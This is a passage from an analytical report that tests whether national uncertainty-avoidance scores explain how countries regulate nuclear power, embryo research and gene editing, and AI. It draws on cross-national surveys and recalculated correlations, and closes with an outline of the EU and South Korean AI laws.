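Dependence on imported fuel gave France, Japan and South Korea a strong motive to build. Denmark, by contrast, had oil and gas in the North Sea, and Austria had plenty of hydropower. This fits the supply prediction without a cultural explanation, because a government short of fuel has the same reason to build reactors whatever its attitude to uncertainty. But imports do not explain everything, as Italy bought most of its energy abroad and still closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987.

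Explanations of this kind can become as flexible as the cultural one. In *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, Jasanoff complains that researchers use economics to explain one country, history to explain another and party conflict to explain a third, without finding a general pattern. Kolb's 18-country comparison partly answers this complaint, because he applied the same measures to every country.

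### Culture and safety rules

A country can permit nuclear power and still regulate it strictly, by requiring extra safety systems or years of inspections. *Nuclear Power in Stagnation*, by the British political scientist David Toke and colleagues, looks for cultural reasons why this strictness differs across six countries: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Russia. This comparison tests culture's effect on regulation better than a count of reactors would, because countries may also stop building for lack of money or demand.

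Toke and colleagues use cultural theory rather than uncertainty avoidance. This theory, associated with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, holds that people pay attention to dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. Egalitarians, for example, tend to distrust technologies run by large, powerful organisations, while people who value hierarchy are more willing to leave safety to official experts. These groups compete in every country, and safety rules become stricter when those who distrust the industry gain influence over regulators.

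Toke and colleagues conclude that cultural contexts, and changes in them, help to explain why some countries have stricter nuclear safety rules than others. They also conclude that nuclear power is expensive more because a dangerous reaction has to be controlled than because standards are unusually strict. Their account can accommodate changes of policy, because the balance between groups can shift. But the argument is circular unless that balance is measured separately from the rules it is supposed to explain.

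Culture may also affect how people apply the rules. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2026), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, concludes that national culture substantially influences *safety culture*, meaning how an organisation and its staff treat safety in their daily work. Two countries with identical laws could therefore run their reactors differently. But this finding is about conduct inside power stations, so it gives no reason to expect one country to ban reactors and another to build them.

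### Stable values and sudden reversals

Hofstede's scores describe values that he expected to change slowly. Germany extended the operating lives of its reactors in the autumn of 2010 and began closing them the following March. South Korea adopted a nuclear phase-out and abandoned it within five years. A fixed score cannot explain the timing of these changes, or of Europe's turn towards stricter rules around 1990.

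Values might instead determine how strongly a country reacts to a shock, in which case Fukushima should have had its largest effects in high-scoring countries. Japan shut every reactor, which is consistent with this, but the accident was on its own territory and it later restarted some of them. Elsewhere, Germany (with a score of 65), Switzerland (58) and Italy (75) turned away from nuclear power in 2011, while France (86) and South Korea (85) kept their programmes.

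The countries that responded to the 2022 threat to energy supply by favouring nuclear power also had a wide range of scores. FES Just Climate's *Mapping nuclear energy* describes Belgium's decision to backtrack on its phase-out after Russia invaded Ukraine, and new commitments to nuclear power in the Netherlands and Bulgaria. Belgium scores 94, the Netherlands 53 and Bulgaria 85. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, after a government without Greens took office.

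The political institutions Kitschelt describes also change slowly, so they cannot explain the timing of these reversals any better than culture can. The timing depended on accidents, fuel prices and elections. Institutions help to explain what happened next. Austria's voters could stop a finished reactor, Sweden's parliament could reverse a thirty-year policy by two votes, and French opponents had few ways to stop a programme that the major parties supported.

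## Embryo research and human gene editing

Laws in this field cover three activities. *Embryo research* uses human embryos in the laboratory, mostly ones left over from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which is fertilisation outside the body. *Embryonic stem cell research* uses cells that can grow into any tissue. Scientists usually obtain these cells by destroying an embryo a few days old. *Heritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and using it to start a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on. Scientists can also edit embryos they don't intend to implant, which many countries treat separately.

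European comparisons are more informative here than for GM crops, because the EU leaves embryo law to its members. There is no international code either, as Matthews and Gallego Marquez note in *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (2019).

### What surveys of national policy found

The broadest survey, by Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), covers 106 countries. Its *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* quote and classify the laws and guidelines found. The totals below come from *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, a press statement by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that took part in the survey.

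| Policy | Heritable editing | Editing for laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear or no policy | 31 | 72 |

*International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* maps an earlier survey of 39 countries, which found that 29 banned heritable changes, four of them only in guidelines. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) reports that no country had approved heritable editing as of June 2024.

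Rules on heritable gene editing hardly vary between countries, so a country's uncertainty score can't predict them. Denmark (with a UAI of 23) and Greece (112) accepted the same wording when they ratified the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty that forbids changes to the genome of a person's descendants. So did 27 more of the 70 countries in the table's first row, which means these 29 countries provide far fewer than 29 independent tests of whether uncertainty scores predict regulation. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that most of the laws also predate gene editing. Legislators in countries with very different public attitudes therefore banned the practice before it was possible.

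The survey has limits as a measure of strictness. In *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explain that they classified each text as written, without examining its national context. Their tables list Sweden as prohibiting laboratory editing, yet the biologist Fredrik Lanner was editing human embryos in Stockholm in 2016 with official approval. Some of the prohibitions are only guidelines. China issued guidelines in 2003 against implanting research embryos. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, prosecutors had to charge him with practising medicine without a licence. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

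### Five countries in an unexpected order

Rules on embryo research differ far more. The table lists five countries in order of UAI.

| Country | UAI | Main law | Research on spare embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 35 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, 1990 | legal with a licence, up to 14 days |
| Germany | 65 | Embryo Protection Act, 1990 | a crime |
| Italy | 75 | Law 40 on assisted reproduction, 2004 | illegal unless it serves the embryo's own health |
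| Israel | 81 | law against cloning and heritable genetic changes, 1999 | no statute forbids it |
| South Korea | 85 | Bioethics and Safety Act, 2004 | legal with ministry approval, up to about 14 days |

The laws in the table do not become consistently stricter as uncertainty avoidance scores rise. Britain fits the theory, but Germany and Italy are much stricter than Israel and South Korea, which have higher scores. Belgium, with a score of 94, doesn't fit either, since its 2003 law lets scientists create embryos for research when spare ones are unsuitable.

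Britain's low score also fits its 2015 decision to allow *mitochondrial donation*, which makes a heritable change by replacing a small, faulty part of an egg's or embryo's DNA with a donor's. But Jasanoff (2008) observes in *Trading Uncertainties* that although British policy was the most permissive in Europe on embryo research and cloning, hostility to GM crops was stronger in Britain than elsewhere.

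### A correlation entangled with religion

None of the comparative studies discussed here reports testing a culture score against embryo law, but the survey by Baylis and colleagues allows a rough test. Hofstede published a UAI score for 26 of the 34 countries that either permit or prohibit laboratory editing. The new calculation below counts prohibition with exceptions as prohibition.

| Countries | Average UAI of those permitting | Average UAI of those prohibiting | Correlation between UAI and prohibition |
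|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 50 (9 countries) | 72 (17 countries) | 0.46 |
| Historically Catholic majority | 35 (Ireland only) | 83 (9 countries) | too few to compare |
| All others | 52 (8 countries) | 60 (8 countries) | 0.18 |

The first row supports the cultural explanation, since chance would produce a correlation that far from zero only about one time in fifty. However, Catholic countries tend to have high UAI scores, and nine of the ten here prohibit the research. Among the other 16 countries, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as the observed one about half the time, and without Greece the two averages are equal.

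The correlation also depends on how countries are classified. Moving Sweden to the permitting side, in line with its practice, raises the overall correlation to 0.57 and the one for the 16 countries to 0.33, which is still not significant. Adding France, which in 2021 dropped its ban on creating genetically modified embryos for research, lowers the overall correlation from 0.46 to 0.39. The data can't show whether Catholicism produces both the anxiety and the prohibition, or whether anxious societies hold on to a church that offers certainty. Reporting the overall correlation without considering religion exaggerates the case for uncertainty avoidance.

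### Churches and parties

Catholic doctrine requires believers to respect human life from fertilisation, which gives them a direct reason to oppose embryo research. Hughes (2015) tested the influence of religion in a regression covering 50 countries. More religious countries were less likely to have permissive stem cell policies, while countries with more public research funding were more likely to have them. The regression also included the type and size of government, literacy and age.

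How religious a country is matters less than whether its churches can block a law. Fink (2009) treats churches as *veto players*, meaning groups whose agreement a government needs in practice. Fink finds that the Catholic Church is a stronger veto player than the Protestant churches, though its strength can have paradoxical effects on policy. In 2005, campaigners in Italy forced a referendum on relaxing Law 40. The result would be valid only if at least half of eligible voters took part, so Italy's bishops urged people to stay at home. Only about a quarter voted, and the law survived.

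A country's main religious denomination alone predicts little about its stem cell rules. *The impact of religion on human embryonic stem cell regulations* compares Britain, Germany and the United States and finds no link between the two that generalizes to other countries. All three countries have strong Protestant traditions, but German Protestants took an unusual position. According to Banchoff (2008), in *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States*, Germany's main Protestant church joined the Catholic bishops in 1989 in declaring that human dignity forbids using an embryo merely as a means.

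American churches campaigned more loudly against embryo research but achieved less. In 1995 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and in 2001 President George W. Bush limited funding for stem cell work. But private laboratories and individual states carried on, and California alone set aside 3 billion dollars. The funding rules did not restrict scientists who worked without federal money, so US law was more permissive than national politics suggested.

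Other religious doctrines are less restrictive. Jewish law generally doesn't give an embryo outside the womb the status of a person, which helps to explain Israel's permissiveness, and Iran's guidelines allow scientists to edit spare embryos for up to 14 days. Neither country is secular, so what a religion teaches about the early embryo matters at least as much as how many people practise it.

Christian Democratic parties often carried church positions into parliament, but other parties also supported restrictions. *Explaining Restrictive ART Policies in Switzerland and Germany* (Rothmayr, 2006) examines laws on assisted reproductive technology (ART), such as IVF and egg donation. The German Christian Democrats, who led the government in 1990, wanted a restrictive law. The Social Democrats wanted a stricter one, and the Greens wanted to ban IVF. The parties of the left were competing with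 each other for votes, which made it harder for Social Democrats who favoured research to be heard.

### The memory of Nazi medicine

The German left had its own reason for caution. Under the Nazis, doctors had sterilised and killed people they considered unfit, and many Greens and Social Democrats feared that selecting embryos would bring such thinking back. Feminists and environmentalists, who distrusted doctors and scientists because of this history, campaigned against reproductive medicine from 1985.

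That history also shaped the constitution, whose first article, written in 1949, declares human dignity inviolable. In 1975 the Constitutional Court struck down a liberal abortion law and held that the state must protect the embryo after implantation. Most lawyers then extended the principle to embryos in the laboratory, and the Ministry of Justice adopted their view when it drafted the 1990 law. Rothmayr regards this legal framing as one cause of the law's strictness.

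Germany's Embryo Protection Act has proved durable. In 2002 parliament voted by 340 to 265 to let researchers import stem cells, provided that foreign laboratories had produced them before 1 January of that year. In 2008 it moved the cutoff to May 2007. By then the main Protestant church had softened its position and the Christian Democrats were divided. Banchoff recounts that even then the minister proposing the change insisted that the Act was not up for debate.

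The Nazi past cannot be the whole explanation, because Switzerland passed almost equally strict laws on reproductive medicine without it. Switzerland also offers a rare comparison of cultures under the same national institutions. Polls and media studies cited by Rothmayr found German-speaking Swiss clearly more critical of these technologies than French and Italian speakers, and opponents launched both popular initiatives on the subject in the German-speaking part of the country. So culture in a broad sense may well have mattered. But Hofstede's UAI scores, 56 for the German-speaking Swiss and 70 for the French-speaking Swiss, would predict more criticism among the French speakers.

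### Doctors, patients and early commissions

Doctors and scientists had the most to lose from a ban on embryo research, and in Germany they failed to prevent one. The medical association and the main research bodies wanted to allow experiments on embryos up to the 14th day, but they found no strong allies. In 1988 public pressure led the research bodies to declare a moratorium on their own work. Patients, who might have made a more human case for research, hardly organised.

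Rothmayr found that Swiss policy depended partly on which ministry was in charge. The Department of Justice led the work on the 1998 reproduction law, which banned egg donation and genetic tests on embryos despite opposition from medical associations. The Federal Office of Public Health, which was friendlier to research, prepared the later stem cell law. That law allowed scientists to derive cells from spare embryos, and 66.4% of voters approved it in 2004. A strong pharmaceutical industry and weaker mobilisation by opponents probably also helped.

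British researchers were better organised, but they also came close to defeat. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 it recommended allowing scientists to study embryos under licence for up to 14 days. At about that point the *primitive streak* appears, a visible line of cells that precedes the nervous system. Most biologists regarded development as continuous, but Jasanoff argues that the rule was credible because it used a boundary people could see and understand.

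In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to stop embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Over the next five years the research lobby became far better organised. Scientists and doctors created a voluntary licensing body, and with patients and sympathetic politicians they formed a campaign group called Progress. In April 1990 the Commons backed research by 364 to 193.

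Early commissions elsewhere had given similar advice without the same result. An American ethics board accepted embryo research in principle in 1979, but the Reagan administration ignored it. Germany's Benda commission proposed allowing some experiments on spare embryos in 1985, but parliament chose a total ban. Expert advice seems to have helped where an organised group kept defending it. Warnock's limit later spread well beyond Britain. Twelve of 22 countries that spend heavily on research had a 14-day limit, according to Rice University's *Global collaboration needed to regulate embryo and embryoid research*.

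### Moral objection and fear of the unknown

Many opponents of embryo research believe that an embryo has the same right to life as a child, and that destroying it is therefore wrong however safe and useful the experiment is. This makes a strict embryo law poor evidence for the cultural explanation, in which people want strict rules because they don't know what a technology will do. A permissive law doesn't necessarily show that people tolerate uncertainty either, because they may simply believe that a five-day-old embryo isn't yet a person.

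Heritable editing attracts both kinds of objection, and one way to tell them apart is to ask whether better evidence would remove them. After He's announcement, the organisers of an international summit said, in a statement quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, that the science was too uncertain and the risks too great for clinical trials, but they also proposed working towards such trials. Their objection rested on uncertainty, so scientists could in principle answer it.

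The official texts collected by Baylis and colleagues give a mixture of reasons. Indian guidelines prohibit heritable gene therapy "under the present state of knowledge", Iran's cite safety, and Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature. Israel's ban is a temporary law that parliament must renew. France's civil code protects the integrity of the human species and Switzerland's constitution cites human dignity, reasons that don't depend on experimental results. The UAI doesn't separate the two groups. India (40) and Russia (95) are in the first, and Switzerland (58) and France (86) are in the second. The Vatican gives both kinds of reason, objecting to risks that nobody can yet control and to IVF itself.

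A dislike of ambiguity could explain why a country draws a clear legal line on embryo research, but not where it draws that line. Defenders of the cultural account could argue that the embryo's moral status is ambiguous and that people who dislike ambiguity want the law to resolve it. Jasanoff offers some support for this in the German case. She argues that legislators tried to keep hard-to-classify things, such as frozen embryos and stem cell lines, from coming into existence because they feared that one exception would lead to more. But Britain's 14-day limit is as precise as Germany's cut-off date for imported cells.

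## What citizens in different countries want from AI regulation

AI is a fairer test of the cultural explanation than embryo research, because much of the argument about AI concerns things nobody yet knows, while many objections to embryo research rest on moral belief. Pollsters have also asked people in many countries what AI rules they want. Researchers can therefore test two intermediate steps in the explanation without first deciding how strict each country's law is. They can check whether people who are uneasy with uncertainty see more danger in AI, and whether people who see more danger want more rules.

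### A test in ten European countries

*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) is the most direct test of these two links. It combines countries' UAI scores with the answers of 7,855 people in ten European countries to a Eurobarometer survey from November 2019, three years before ChatGPT launched.

Respondents first said which of several problems they worried AI could cause, then chose the statement they most agreed with about how to ensure that AI is ethical. About 58% chose "public policy intervention is needed", 18% said the industry could deal with these issues itself, and 24% chose neither.

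The table shows how each worry was related to the UAI and to these choices. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not. B is the change in the log of these odds for each extra UAI point.

| Worry about AI | Share naming it | B for the UAI | Odds of wanting public intervention | Odds of leaving it to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody to complain to (accountability) | 39% | 0.015 | 1.38 times as high | 0.77 times as high |
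| Unclear who is responsible, for example after a self-driving car accident | 50% | 0.010 | 1.39 times as high | 1.43 times as high |
| Discrimination, for example in recruitment | 44% | −0.002, not significant | 2.09 times as high | 0.85 times as high |

A B of 0.015 applies to a single point on the index. Over 20 points, it would raise the share of people worried about accountability from 39% to about 47%. The first two rows support both links. People in countries with higher scores were more worried about accountability and responsibility, and people with those worries were more likely to want public intervention. However, the UAI did not predict worry about discrimination, which was the worry most closely tied to wanting intervention.

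The overall relationship does not fit the cultural explanation. With the control variables included, the UAI had no significant relationship with support for public intervention (B = −0.001). The raw correlation was −0.143, so people in high-UAI countries were, if anything, slightly less likely to want intervention. They were more likely to trust the industry to regulate itself (B = 0.016). With that coefficient, a 20-point increase in the UAI would raise the share of people giving this answer from 18% to about 23%.

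### An indirect effect without an overall effect

Wilczek and colleagues concluded that uncertainty avoidance affects support for government regulation *indirectly*, through worry. An indirect effect can exist without an overall one if something else works against it:

overall effect = effect through worry + effect by all other routes

Suppose that ten more people in every hundred worry about AI in an anxious country than in a calm one, and that worry leads five of those ten to ask for regulation. If greater distrust of officials in the anxious country puts five other people off regulation, the two countries will have equal support despite the effect of worry. An older version of the method required researchers to find an overall effect before looking for an indirect one like this. Many methodologists have since dropped that condition, and Wilczek and colleagues followed them.

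Wilczek and colleagues found no clear sign in their ten-country data that distrust of government reduces support for public intervention in high-UAI countries. Such an effect is plausible because Hofstede found more distrust in those countries. But when Wilczek and colleagues held each worry constant, the remaining relationship between the UAI and support for intervention was between −0.002 and 0.000, and never significant.

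A simpler explanation is that the indirect effect was too small to notice. According to a new calculation from the published coefficients, a 20-point rise in the UAI would increase the share of people who worry about accountability by about seven percentage points and the share who worry about responsibility by about five. Each worry raises the probability that a person wants public intervention by about eight percentage points. Together, the two worries would therefore increase support for intervention by only about one percentage point.

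Respondents who worried about responsibility were more likely to choose either government regulation or self-regulation, and the link held for each answer separately. Since they could choose only one of the two, they must have been less likely to choose neither. Naming a problem may partly show that someone has thought about AI at all. The survey also cannot show whether the worry or the preference came first, since people who already favour regulation may be quicker to name a danger.

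### Five pairs of countries

The positive results for the UAI depend on much less information than 7,855 interviews would normally provide. Every respondent in a country has the same UAI score, so there are only ten scores to compare, two of them identical. Wilczek and colleagues also controlled for the type of media system, because news coverage may influence how people see AI. This sorted the ten countries into five pairs. With this control, any relationship with the UAI can be estimated only from the differences within each pair.

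The table shows the pairs. The percentages are approximate and come from a new calculation based on the correlations that Wilczek and colleagues published.

| Pair | UAI scores | Gap | Worried about accountability | Want public intervention | Leave it to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Sweden | 23, 29 | 6 | 42% | 69% | 8% |
| Ireland, United Kingdom | 35, 35 | 0 | 35% | 62% | 22% |
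| Germany, Austria | 65, 70 | 5 | 35% | 57% | 19% |
| Italy, France | 75, 86 | 11 | 50% | 63% | 16% |
| Czech Republic, Poland | 74, 93 | 19 | 36% | 39% | 25% |

Only about 4% of the variation in respondents' UAI scores lies within the pairs, and the media controls discard the rest. Ireland and the United Kingdom contribute nothing to the estimate because their scores are equal. Pairs with a wide gap between their scores count for much more than pairs with a narrow one, and about two-thirds of the information comes from comparing Czechs with Poles. Any other difference between those two countries that affects worry about AI could produce the same coefficient.

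Comparisons between the country pairs, which the controls remove, give the cultural explanation little support. Denmark and Sweden have the lowest UAI scores, yet their citizens worried about accountability more than people in any other pair except Italy and France. They were also the most likely to want public intervention and the least likely to leave the matter to industry. The raw correlation of −0.143 is not strong evidence against the cultural explanation, because much of it comes from low support in the Czech Republic and Poland, which differ from the other eight countries in income and political history.

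Wilczek and colleagues used ordinary logistic regressions, which treat respondents as independent. But people in the same country share newspapers, politicians and recent scandals, so another thousand interviews in Poland would do little to separate the effect of Poland's UAI from everything else about Poland. If the two countries in a pair typically differed by just five percentage points for reasons unrelated to uncertainty avoidance, the margin of error would more than double, and none of the UAI's three significant relationships (with the two worries and with self-regulation) would remain significant.

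The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) overstates this fragile result. It cites the ten-country study as evidence that the French, Italians and Poles, whose countries have high UAI scores, tend to want stricter control of AI. Wilczek and colleagues, who ran the study, found no overall relationship between UAI scores and support for stricter control.

### Reactions to ChatGPT

A *multilevel model* accounts for shared nationality by giving each country its own starting level and testing whether the UAI explains the differences between those levels. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) used one to study 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the first two months after its release, written by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. A language model classified each tweet's stance, agreeing with human coders 87% of the time. It also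 inferred users' countries and occupations from their profiles, which left about 705,000 users with a known country and Hofstede scores.

About 51% of the tweets were neutral and 31% were positive. The higher a country's UAI, the less likely its users were to post a positive tweet rather than a neutral one (coefficient −0.002 per UAI point, p = 0.016). A 50-point difference, about the gap between the United Kingdom and France, would lower the share of positive tweets by roughly two percentage points. Rauchfleisch and colleagues report no matching rise in negative tweets, and users from high-UAI countries did not join the discussion later than others.

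Users' jobs mattered at least as much. O*NET, an American database of occupations, rates how much skill in writing, mathematics and programming each job requires. One extra point on the writing scale lowered the odds of a positive tweet by about as much as 50 extra points of UAI did. An extra point on the mathematics scale raised the odds by nearly as much. This may be because writers saw AI as a competitor, while statisticians saw it as a tool. The pattern fits an explanation based on economic interests, although nobody had organised those interests into a lobby.

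Individualism, Hofstede's score for how much a country puts the individual before the group, was the more consistent cultural predictor. Users from individualistic countries joined earlier and were more negative, though Rauchfleisch and colleagues had expected them to be more positive.

The study is better designed than the ten-country comparison, and its result is in the direction the cultural explanation predicts. But the effect is small, and the sample includes only people who chose to tweet about a new product, with 26% of the tweets coming from the United States. People can also be unenthusiastic about a chatbot without wanting a law to regulate it.

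### Choosing between rules in seven countries

People can easily say yes when a poll asks whether AI needs regulation, because they give up nothing by agreeing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) instead reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries had to choose between different kinds of rules. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare and picked one from each pair.

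Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each one changes people's choices. Across all seven countries, aiming for safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Government control and international rules each added about three points.

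The table sets the national results beside the UAI. A negative figure in the last column means that respondents preferred technology firms to governments.

| Country | UAI | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Preference for safety, in points | Preference for government, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 | 5.59 | 1 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 5.54 | 22 | 5 |
| India | 40 | 4.77 | 3 | 2 |
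| United States | 46 | 5.40 | 17 | 3 |
| South Africa | 49 | 5.07 | 14 | −3 |
| Germany | 65 | 5.30 | 21 | 6 |
| Brazil | 76 | 5.28 | 9 | −3 |

Lundgren and Tallberg did not use Hofstede's scores, so the correlations given here are newly calculated. The UAI correlates at −0.18 with agreement that AI requires regulation, at 0.24 with the preference for safety and at −0.57 with the preference for government. With seven countries, only a correlation stronger than about 0.75 would be statistically significant, so these results do not rule out a cultural effect. The negative correlation with the preference for government is in the same direction as the raw European result, in which people in high-UAI countries were less keen on government regulation.

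The UAI scores of Britain and Germany are 30 points apart, but the British and the Germans preferred safety by almost the same margin. China and Britain are only five points apart on the index, yet differ by 21 percentage points in that preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India give more weight to growth. They also suggest Brazilians and South Africans are more open to rules made by firms because their states are less equipped to govern complex technology.

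The survey also separated risk from uncertainty, a distinction that matters for Hofstede's theory. Respondents said whether they saw AI as a risk or an opportunity and how predictable they thought its consequences were. Those who found AI unpredictable preferred safety to innovation more strongly, as Hofstede's theory predicts. But they were slightly less likely than others to agree that AI requires regulation (r = −0.07), while those who saw AI as a risk were slightly more likely to agree (r = 0.11). Both correlations are very weak, but they give no reason to think that demand for regulation comes from uncertainty rather than expected harm.

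Some of the national differences may reflect the quality of the samples. About 39% of all respondents, and 53% of those in India, failed a demanding attention check. Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal highly, so their 5.59 may partly reflect a habit of agreeing. That habit has less effect on choices between proposals, and the main results were slightly stronger among people who passed the attention check.

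### Democracy and optimism about science

A country's political institutions are associated with public attitudes to AI as well as with its laws. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy scores (0 to 10) with a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, with average acceptance 0.133 lower for each extra point of democracy. Democracy scores alone accounted for 49% of the variation between countries (a correlation of about −0.70).

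When Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for national income, age, sex, education and knowledge of AI, the fall shrank to 0.046 but remained significant. The corresponding result for trust in AI was no longer significant. Their full model has 11 explanatory variables for only 47 countries, so the exact figure is uncertain. Democracy scores from 2017 gave similar results, so the recent spread of AI is unlikely to have produced the pattern by changing political systems.

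Kiss and Rosa-García offer several possible reasons, including that people used to opaque decisions by officials may mind opaque decisions by machines less. Critics of AI may also find it easier to speak up in a democracy. The study checked for individualism but not uncertainty avoidance, so it does not directly compare the effects of institutions with those of the UAI. Its findings still make it risky to attribute a national difference in attitudes to culture without considering the political system.

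General optimism about science also predicts people's views on AI, and may not be reflected in a national culture score. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Of those who gave an opinion, 57% thought AI was good for humanity. The best predictor of their opinion was whether they thought science and technology made the world better, and this was among the leading predictors in every country.

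Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into 11 groups with similar values, without using their views on AI. The share with a favourable opinion of AI ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups. One value, secular reasoning, was associated with a favourable view of AI in one group and, less certainly, with an unfavourable view in another. A single national score with one fixed effect therefore describes these attitudes poorly.

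### The latest polls

People in most countries are both hopeful and worried about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the 37 countries in Gallup's 2026 poll. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that worry was high in Western countries. A separate poll, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often felt both.

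People are more pessimistic when asked about jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a 37-country survey by the US-based Pew Research Center, which also found pessimism about economic inequality. The same public can therefore look optimistic or anxious depending on whether a pollster asks about AI in general or about work.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that in spring 2024, majorities in all 11 countries surveyed wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support was around 60% in Italy and South Korea, whose UAI scores are 75 and 85, and above 80% in the United Kingdom, which scores 35. Three countries are too few to establish a correlation, but these three, which were at the extremes of the survey, are in the opposite order from the one the UAI predicts.

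Sacchi and Buzzelli also report that demand for strict rules on workplace AI depended heavily on the scenario respondents were given. It was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising firms' profits, and much lower when new jobs also appeared. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum. A stable national dislike of uncertainty would not by itself produce such large changes within the same population.

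Trust in government fits Hofstede's theory better. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks, the lowest share. Greece has the highest UAI of all, while India scores only 40. Israel and Germany are exceptions, since about two-thirds or more of people in each trusted their country, even though Israel scores 81. Still, if people in high-UAI countries tend to distrust their governments, some who fear AI may see little point in asking officials to control it.

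People may also prefer a foreign regulator to their own. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), which draws on the same survey, reports that a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A low-trust public might therefore support strict EU rules while doubting that its own government could write them.

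### Whether opinion changes the law

None of these researchers followed public opinion and AI law in the same countries over time, so there is little evidence on whether one changes the other. Lundgren and Tallberg come closest, by comparing what people chose with the approaches of the major powers. People most liked the combination of safety, government control and international rules, which resembles the EU's approach. They least liked the combination of innovation, control by firms and national rules, which Lundgren and Tallberg regard as close to the American approach.

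Americans preferred safety to innovation by 17 percentage points and governments to firms by three, so their country's policy in late 2025 did not follow their stated preferences. They also agreed slightly more strongly than Germans that AI requires regulation. Differences in public demand therefore cannot easily explain why the EU regulated more strictly. Opinion may still affect law after a delay, or voters may care too little about AI to punish politicians who ignore them.

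Differences between social groups might explain part of the gap. Respondents with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than respondents with none of these, by 8.5 percentage points, and government control more strongly, by 8.6 points. If politicians and officials share this group's views, they will be less inclined than the public to put safety first, although the survey did not include politicians.

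Wilczek and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may help explain why the EU took years to negotiate its AI Act. Their survey predates those negotiations, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not examine how any government negotiated or voted. In 2019, about 69% of Danes and Swedes wanted public intervention in AI, compared with about 39% of Czechs and Poles, and the same EU regulation now applies to all four countries.

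## National AI laws and the uncertainty scores

The seven jurisdictions compared here cover almost the whole range of the UAI, from Singapore (8) to Japan (92). Their AI laws also vary widely. The EU can fine a company 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned use of AI, while Japan's AI act contains no penalties.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers every sector. It binds companies that develop, import or distribute AI systems, and those that use them in their work. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that it applies to those who place AI on the EU market, wherever in the world they are based. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) lists eight practices the original Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The Act's heaviest duties concern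 *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants or help decide asylum claims. Their developers must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the system.

By early December 2026 the EU was applying the Act's bans, its duties for developers of general-purpose models and its labelling rules. The high-risk duties did not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed them.

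South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its official table of contents lists 17 articles on developing AI and its industry, and ten on ethics and trustworthiness (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Companies must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative or *high-impact* AI. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in any of ten listed fields, such as drinking water, loans and school assessment, or in others the government adds. Operators of these systems need a risk management plan, human supervision and a way to explain results.

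Further safety duties can apply to advanced systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. One system could fall under both sets of rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. But the Korean Act does not ban any use of AI, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the science ministry will generally defer these fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

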